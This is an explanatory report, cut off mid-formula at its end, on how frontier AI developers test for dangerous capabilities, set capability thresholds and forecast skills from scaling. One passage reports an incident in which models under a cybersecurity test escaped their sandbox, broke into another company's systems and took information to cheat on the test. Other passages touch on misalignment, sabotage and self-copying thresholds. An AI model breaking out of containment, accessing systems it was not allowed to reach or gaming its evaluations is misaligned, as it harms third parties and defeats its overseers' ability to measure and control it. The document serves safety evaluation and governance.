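# How AI developers detect and monitor dangerous capabilities as frontier models scale

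## What developers watch for as models grow

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for skills that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run critical infrastructure. They do this because nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, learns its abilities from data and practice rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in an ordinary program. Each round of scaling, in which a developer adds computing power, data and training to make a stronger model, can therefore produce skills the developer didn't plan for.

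### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice.

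Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other content. With text, the network is trained to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. Scaling pretraining means using a larger network, more data and more computation. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, for the most compute-intensive models, training computation grows about fivefold a year and training data about 2.5-fold. Better methods have also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Together, the extra computation and better methods increase "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for gains in efficiency, ten- to thirtyfold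 a year.

Reinforcement learning belongs to the next stage, post-training. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes the reward depends on what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can depend on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, so developers can train the model on many attempts without human grading. Scaling reinforcement learning means using more tasks, more attempts and more computation. The gains are uneven. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, points out that training favors skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, which is close to the skills a hacker needs.

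A finished model can still become more capable depending on how people use it. Developers can turn it into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands, browse the web, keep notes and work through many steps toward a goal. A model can also use more computation on each problem by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Scaling at this stage means longer reasoning, more attempts and better tools, all with the same weights. Bengio and colleagues found that by the end of 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, although larger pretraining runs still helped. The size of a training run is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model can do, which complicates rules that use training computation to decide which models need scrutiny. Test results also hold only for the tools and computation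 that the testers allowed.

### Capability and misalignment

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm if people misused the model or lost control of it. CSIS counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, which depends on who is using the model. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a lone amateur without centrifuges, but it may do more for a state that already has a nuclear industry. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the best tools they would otherwise have.

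Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. A model can have dangerous capabilities without being misaligned, or the reverse. An obedient model with expert hacking skills is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, while a model that ignores its instructions but can do very little is mostly a nuisance. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to propose separate tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

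The rule puts capability first for good practical reasons. Bad intent can come from the user, so showing that the model behaves well is not enough. Good behavior is also harder to establish than capability, because testers would need assurance across a huge range of situations. But developers cannot judge how likely harm is from capability alone, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also measuring a model's propensities.

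On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarizes, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The incident involved both capability and propensity, because the models were able to break in and did so without being asked.

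### The three areas most developers track

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of these policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that three threats recur most often.

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Developers watch this area because a biological attack could kill on a very large scale and a model might give novices expertise that only specialists now have. Several policies add radiological and nuclear weapons and use the abbreviation CBRN for the whole group.
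- **Cyberattack.** Here the whole operation takes place on computers, so a capable agent can carry out much of it directly, and at a speed and scale that human teams cannot match.
- **Automated AI research.** If models speed up the work of building better models, each advance could hasten the next, and every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner than safeguards do.

Some companies also track mass persuasion, deception of the developer, or a model's ability to copy itself and pay for its own computing. The main list is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades nine AI companies, quotes one reviewer who criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies do not discuss how they choose which risks to track.

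### Why developers must test for skills

A developer chooses the size of a training run, the data and the tasks the model practices, but does not choose every skill the model learns. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers could produce models skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without intending to.

Developers can limit some dangerous capabilities by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and Anthropic experimented with limiting cyber skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, one of its 2026 models. But useful and harmful skills overlap heavily. For example, repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first. Developers can also only partly predict what a larger model will be able to do, because overall performance rises fairly steadily with scale while particular skills can appear abruptly.

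A skill can also go unnoticed in a model that people already use. Researchers had worked with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for many months before they showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance, without any change to the model itself. So if a model doesn't show a skill in a test, the reason may be how the testers prompted it.

One clear success shows that a model has a capability, but a model that fails a hundred times might still have succeeded with better prompts, tools or persistence. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

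### Four kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, stresses in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that evaluations differ widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. A raw score means little without a comparison, such as the performance of human experts, an earlier model, or people without AI help.

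The cheapest kind of test is the question set, a fixed list of problems with known answers that a computer can usually grade. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-5.5 on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Developers can repeat such a test on many versions of a model and compare the scores. It mainly measures knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails and asks again. The questions may also have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score may show only memory.

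An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, then checks what it achieved. The standard example in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge, where the model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes such exercises, which test whether the model can carry out an attack, from question sets, which measure the breadth and depth of its knowledge. Scores depend heavily on the test conditions, so similar percentages can measure quite different things. OpenAI's capture-the-flag figure for GPT-5.5 estimates the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds, whereas Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, is based on a single attempt per task.

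Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Experimenters randomly assign participants to use either the model or only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how well each group does. These trials give the most direct evidence about misuse by novices, but they are also the slowest and most expensive way to get evidence. A small trial can miss a real effect because of statistical noise, and a well-run trial gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Such trials remain rare. The Future of Life Institute's index states that no company ran one on the flagship models it reviewed, although its grading sheets list preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial for Google DeepMind.

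In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and probe the model however they see fit, so they can follow up on a worrying answer, which a fixed test cannot do. Nine biologists and two chemists did this with Claude Opus 4.7. They found it strong at pulling together published work, weak at tasks that needed a novel approach, and overconfident about what was feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) accepts that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but argues that it cannot show on its own whether the model systematically helps non-experts, because that requires a baseline for comparison. Results also depend on who is on the team and what instructions they receive.

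Developers combine these methods, often starting with tests that take few resources and moving to ones that take more. In the typical order the Frontier Model Forum describes, testing can stop if a new model scores clearly below one that the developer has already judged safe. Otherwise, testers look for the specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. If the model seems to remove every bottleneck they can identify, they simulate a large part of the threat from end to end. In practice, developers often run these steps in parallel.

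### From first experiments to common practice

These tests began on a small scale. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and the first Claude in 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, checked whether the models could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves. OpenAI and its red-teamers also tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues set out a general program for such work. That December, Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) described tests in which the strongest models solved entry-level capture-the-flag challenges, struggled with tasks that needed longer planning, and were far from succeeding at most of the self-copying tasks. Phuong and colleagues (2024) then published evaluations of Gemini models across several risk areas, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents.

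Company safety frameworks spread over the same period. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, five had a published framework by June 2026, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none. The index found no biological-risk results for those four companies' flagship models. Z.ai published a CyberGym score for its GLM-5 model, but presented it as a measure of performance and did not link it to risk. Published frameworks can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best reached 34%.

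Legislators have started to require this practice. Laws in California, New York and Illinois call for large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what industry already does, so the leading companies may have to change less than the laws suggest.

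Shevlane and colleagues had outlined most of the procedure that these policies and laws assume. A developer first defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that would call for stronger safeguards. It uses earlier and smaller models to predict how close the next one will come to the threshold, and schedules tests during training and before release. After running the tests, it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or come too close to rule that out. If so, it adds safeguards, restricts access, or delays or shrinks the next training run. Even a sound test is of little use if it finishes after the decision it should have informed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

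## How a feared harm becomes a capability threshold

A capability threshold starts with threat modeling, in which a developer works out how a particular kind of attacker, or a misaligned model, could cause severe harm. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes OpenAI as saying this work includes finding "where critical bottlenecks exist for different threat actors" and how a model might help them. The developer then has to turn this account into a description of a testable capability.

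### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model needs an actor, a series of steps and an outcome. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers much smaller harms, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

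Developers next need to find the step where a model's help would matter most. Help matters less at steps that are already easy or that will stay hard no matter how good the advice is. For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both focus on expertise. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about scale as well as skill, since automation could sharply increase the number of attacks even if none of them is new.

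The developer then states how much help from the model would change the risk. A usable threshold specifies who gets the help, what they could have done without it, and what they can do with it. Almost any textbook gives some help to somebody, so a threshold without these details would be impossible to test.

Testers cannot stage the feared event, so they use substitute tests, such as questions about laboratory problems or attacks on practice computers. Finally, the developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic (2026) said it hoped such if-then commitments would act as a "forcing function", making its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

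OpenAI tracks a risk with capability thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal route to the harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement criterion can exclude very serious risks. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but has no tracked threshold for either, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

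### The thresholds in force

OpenAI defines two capability levels in each area it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) lists four thresholds. For each, it gives Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

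| Developer and area | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
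| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse for outside release, and against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Same halt as for biological Critical |
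| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Same halt as for biological Critical |
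| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Company: keep or improve current protections. Industry: strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Company: extend protections to more uses. Industry: make the same argument for better-resourced attackers |
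| Anthropic, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage raising the odds of a later catastrophe is plausible | Company: report on capabilities, propensities and monitoring. Industry: strong argument that the sabotage will not happen |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Company: ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments. Industry: strong arguments covering state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves |

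A developer can test hacking skills closely without tying the results to a capability threshold. Anthropic tests for them this way, and its list has no separate threshold for cyberattack.

The two companies also set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a fivefold speedup over 2024. The baselines differ, but a developer whose progress doubled could pass Anthropic's threshold while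 still being well short of OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level is worded similarly but covers high-impact attacks. AI research has two levels, one for substantially accelerating progress and another for fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a structured argument for the model's safety before launching it externally. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. The Critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on an estimate of expected harm,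 which a test score alone cannot provide.

The policies that define capability thresholds change often. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise its framework, but it was still applying its April 2025 thresholds in September. Late that month, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework for documenting safety before it continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

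### OpenAI's biological High level in practice

The harm behind this threshold is more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups using known agents. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not an untrained member of the public. This is close to Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, whereas Anthropic's also includes deploying it and requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's description without meeting Anthropic's.

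OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, small increases could add up to a great deal of help without any of them looking alarming. With a fixed baseline, a new model can count as High even if it is no more useful to a novice than models already on the market. OpenAI considers other companies' releases later, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

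The threshold doesn't define "meaningful" help numerically. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats it as the second of three tiers and adds examples. At this tier, OpenAI expects information similar to what a subject-matter expert would say in conversation, hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. But the examples for the tier below include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A model at either tier could therefore score well on troubleshooting, so testers have to judge how difficult the problems were and whether a novice could have used the answers.

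OpenAI starts with automated tests. Experts wrote questions covering five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it, including laboratory troubleshooting. One such test is the set of 350 virology questions that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5. Other tests check whether a model can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model, testers use its most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses.

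More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. An uplift trial matches the wording of the threshold most closely, but a control group searching today's internet has somewhat different resources from one in 2021, and the experimenters still have to decide how large a difference is "meaningful". There is less evidence on chemical weapons, because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could be more capable of helping with chemical weapons than its rating implies.

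Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In June 2025, the company announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. Notebookcheck reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated High in biology, below Critical.

### Alerts and ruling out

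Laboratory studies are slow, so developers use quicker tests to decide when to look more closely. An alert threshold is a test result set below the capability threshold, so that developers can tell when a model is getting close to it. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests, and a model that triggers an alert might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing.

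OpenAI similarly uses an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. If a model scores below it, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. If it scores higher, the group can ask for a deep dive or decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold. It makes sense to set the indicative threshold low, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed alarm could put a dangerous model into use without the right safeguards. But it is hard to say how low it should be. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a fixed safety buffer, which the company dropped a year later because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

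The quick tests are better at ruling out a capability than at showing that a model has it. A model that cannot answer questions about why a common laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to guide a novice through a much harder project. But even if it answers them well, the novice might still fail for lack of manual skill, materials or patience. OpenAI also notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

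Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on good elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. As models improve, they start passing the quick tests, so those tests can no longer rule the capability out. The developer then doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, and the studies that could settle the question take months.

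In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rules to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, instead of waiting for the model to pass a test chosen in advance. Under this rule, uncertainty counts in favor of adding safeguards. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

Developers had practical reasons to accept this. An unnecessary precaution delays a product's launch and makes it more likely to refuse legitimate work, but releasing a model without the precautions it needs could contribute to mass casualties. Anthropic also judged the cost of its ASL-3 protections to the company reasonable. These protections came into force in May 2025 and include tighter security for model weights and filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content.

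On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The company immediately tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold.

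OpenAI based the later finding on expert testing as well as a benchmark score. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that material about those flaws had leaked into its training data. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, which is strong evidence that the capability was present. OpenAI still had to use judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples concern browser software and one operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safeguards for internal use include encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all its work with tools, and blocking internal use until it has passed alignment tests.

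### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's original policy depended heavily on knowing when a model had reached a threshold. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic replaced that arrangement in February 2026, partly because the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

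Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the position between evidence of safety and evidence of danger, and its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial. Those results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

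Anthropic added the safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for doing so and had little effect in a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth.

Ambiguity was only part of why Anthropic loosened its commitments, since the company had handled it reasonably well until then by taking precautions. The higher levels also required safeguards that might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. A company that can't put the required safeguards in place may have to stop, which makes it much harder to keep acting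 on mere suspicion.

The changes to the policy support Anthropic's claim that capability thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic demoted an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, after deciding that the abilities described did not call for stronger safeguards. It revised the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant, because the trend might simply continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

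This history can also be read less charitably, since the company was redefining thresholds while its models were approaching them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on for important decisions. ailabwatch had made a related complaint about OpenAI in 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It considered the new framework clearly better than the old one but "underspecified" and not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally did not state in the safeguards sections how much assurance it would need.

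The critics are right that developers leave these decisions largely to their own leaders. OpenAI allows "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Fixed test scores would leave less room for discretion, but a company could follow them exactly even after the tests had stopped measuring the danger.

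Outside review could limit that discretion even without fixed scores. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain one only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model the company has concluded is over the automated-research threshold, which it has found hard to define. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

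## Predicting and tracking capability as training scales up

To have safeguards ready in time, a developer has to estimate how capable a model will be before training finishes. Developers can accurately predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. It is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do, which is what capability thresholds depend on.

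### The law that links loss to computation

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers compute the loss. They give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, and average the results. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives zero. The average is also called log-perplexity.

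In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed that loss falls along a simple curve, a power law, as developers add computation. OpenAI later used this form of it:

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

*L* is the loss and *C* is the computation spent on training. Researchers find the constants *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to small training runs. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer added, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent *b* determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The 2020 paper, which left out *c*, put *b* at about 0.05 for models that use their computation efficiently. At that value, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%.

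OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a large model's loss from the results of smaller models. OpenAI fitted a scaling curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, the company used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

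OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding skill. Using training runs with at most a thousandth of the computation, it forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only for skills that small models show at least occasionally. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, for example, models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

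### Why loss does not show which skills will appear

Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, most of which are unrelated to any given skill. A model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at punctuation, French, chemistry or code, and developers can't tell which from the average. So a developer might correctly predict the loss of its next model without knowing whether the model will be able to find flaws in a web browser.

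*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew wide attention to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper called these abilities emergent. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, like adding three-digit numbers, across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous skills behave like this, a developer could test a series of models, find no sign of a skill, and then train a larger model that has it.

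Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in capability came from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). At 90% per step the success rate is 12%, and at 95% it is 36%. Counting only completed tasks therefore shows almost no progress and then a sudden improvement, while scoring the individual steps shows a steady climb.

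There was good evidence that apparent jumps in capability can come from how a test is scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by their distance from the correct string of digits, the improvement looked smooth. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

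Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. On some tasks, models do no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under a score that gives partial credit. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend not only on how much probability a model gives the right option but also on how it spreads probability over the wrong ones, which is harder to forecast.

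In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models attempt each problem a very large number of times, until they succeeded, to measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. With these measurements, they predicted the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% before training it. Some of the apparent suddenness of new abilities therefore came from tests too coarse to detect earlier progress. But the researchers also found skills whose improvement accelerated with scale in a way that the standard power law could not fit.

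The mirage argument is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities because an attack that fails at step 19 of 20 does no harm, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Scoring each step can give earlier warning if testers know what the steps are and can measure them separately. The 20-step calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the attempt and that mistakes are independent of each other. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the per-step figures suggest, perhaps a lot better.

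### Forecasts of particular skills

Several groups have tried to forecast specific skills anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first used small training runs to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers on a set of school science questions. It then converted that probability into an accuracy score, also using results from older models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and was only slightly too low. Any error in the first stage of this method carries over into the second, so predicting accuracy directly from computation can work better.

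School science questions may also be an easy case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data and found that performance followed the expected pattern in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup could alter the trend. A good forecast on one test is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed benchmark results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and within each model family these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. The researchers could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, which is useful when agent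 tests are slow and expensive. But to use this method before training a model, a developer would have to forecast the simpler scores too.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task of interest, which made the skill appear in models that would otherwise have been too weak to show it. With more training examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They used this trend to estimate when the skill would appear without the extra training. On four standard benchmarks, the method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. Training computation is growing about fivefold a year, so when the method works, it can give a little over ten months of warning.

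Agents are harder to forecast because their results depend on tools and scaffolding as well as on the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods against past results from 38 models. They then used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons by human users, and used that rating to predict its scores on benchmarks of software repair, hacking and AI research engineering.

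In early 2025, researchers predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would complete 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about 81%. An error of six points over most of a year is quite good. The researchers predicted only 54% for agents with little elicitation, meaning that testers put little effort into drawing out their abilities. The predicted effect of that effort was therefore much larger than the forecasting error. The forecast also depended on having a suitable benchmark on which agents could still improve, and the most dangerous skills often lack one.

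Newer work from 2026 mostly forecasts overall capability rather than single skills, which requires a way of measuring overall capability.

### How many tests become one index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because nearly every model fails it at first and nearly every model passes it a few years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this method.

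The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the version it used to combine several mathematics tests. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the loss formula, it is:

$$P = \sigma(k(\theta - d))$$

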